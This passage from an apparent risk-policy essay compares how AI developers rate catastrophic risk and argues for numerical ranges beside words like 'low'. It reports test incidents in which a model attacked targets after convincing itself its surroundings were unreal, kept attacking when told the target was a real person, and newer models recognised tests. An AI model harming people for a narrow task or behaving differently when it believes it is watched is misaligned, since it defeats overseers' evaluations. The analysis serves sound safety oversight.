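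Anthropic's explanation, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is closer to the first case. It attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither problem requires a hidden plan. According to the Casar letter, in one of the earlier incidents Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then convinced itself that they were not.

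Later tests weaken the innocent explanation. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

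The incidents should affect an estimate for Harm C, even though none of them came near a catastrophe and nine bad runs out of 43 do not mean a 21% chance of one. Anthropic was right to raise its rating after the first disclosures. Stating in advance which events would change a rating, and by how much, would be better still, because otherwise a company can decide after each incident that the old rating still fits.

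A company can also learn that an old rating was wrong when it was published. In August Anthropic revealed that its filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company retroactively raised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low". No disaster had occurred, so the correction came from checking the assumptions behind the rating. Companies can check their estimates of loss-of-control risk in the same way.

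### Tiers at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are based on capability tiers instead of overall ratings of catastrophic risk. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind's September 2025 test for loss of control also depends on what the company can still rule out.

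| | Anthropic's risk reports | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| What the company judges | Expected catastrophic harm after safeguards | Whether a model has reached a dangerous capability |
| Typical result | "Low" | "Critical", or "cannot rule out" |
| Effect of not knowing | The company may choose a higher rating | The company may have to treat the model as dangerous |
| What a reader still cannot tell | What probability the word stands for | How likely a catastrophe is once the safeguards are in place |

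For a rare catastrophe, the wording "cannot rule out" has an advantage over "low" because it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to release the model. A tier is less informative once a model has reached it, because two models could both be "critical" even if one has far better safeguards. An overall rating is supposed to capture that difference.

The two formats can work together, as they do at Anthropic, which uses capability thresholds in its scaling policy and ratings in its risk reports. The combination was useful in METR's November review, where the reviewers accepted the rating but questioned whether the models were still below the threshold. They could not have questioned this if the report had contained only the word "low."

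### Putting numbers beside the words

Anthropic could remove much of the ambiguity by publishing a numerical range for each term, such as an annual chance between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 for "very low". Readers could then multiply the factors and see how large the August change was. The company would also have to define the size of the catastrophe and the time period.

Anthropic has a reasonable objection to giving a single number. In the August section on automated research, it wrote that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A single number would hide that disagreement, and readers might take it for a measurement, but a single word such as "low" hides the disagreement too. The company could ask each person who prepared the report for a range, publish all the ranges without names, and repeat the exercise for the next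 report. A regulator would learn more from the ranges than from the word "low" if, for example, half of them were near an annual risk of one in a million and the other half near 1%.
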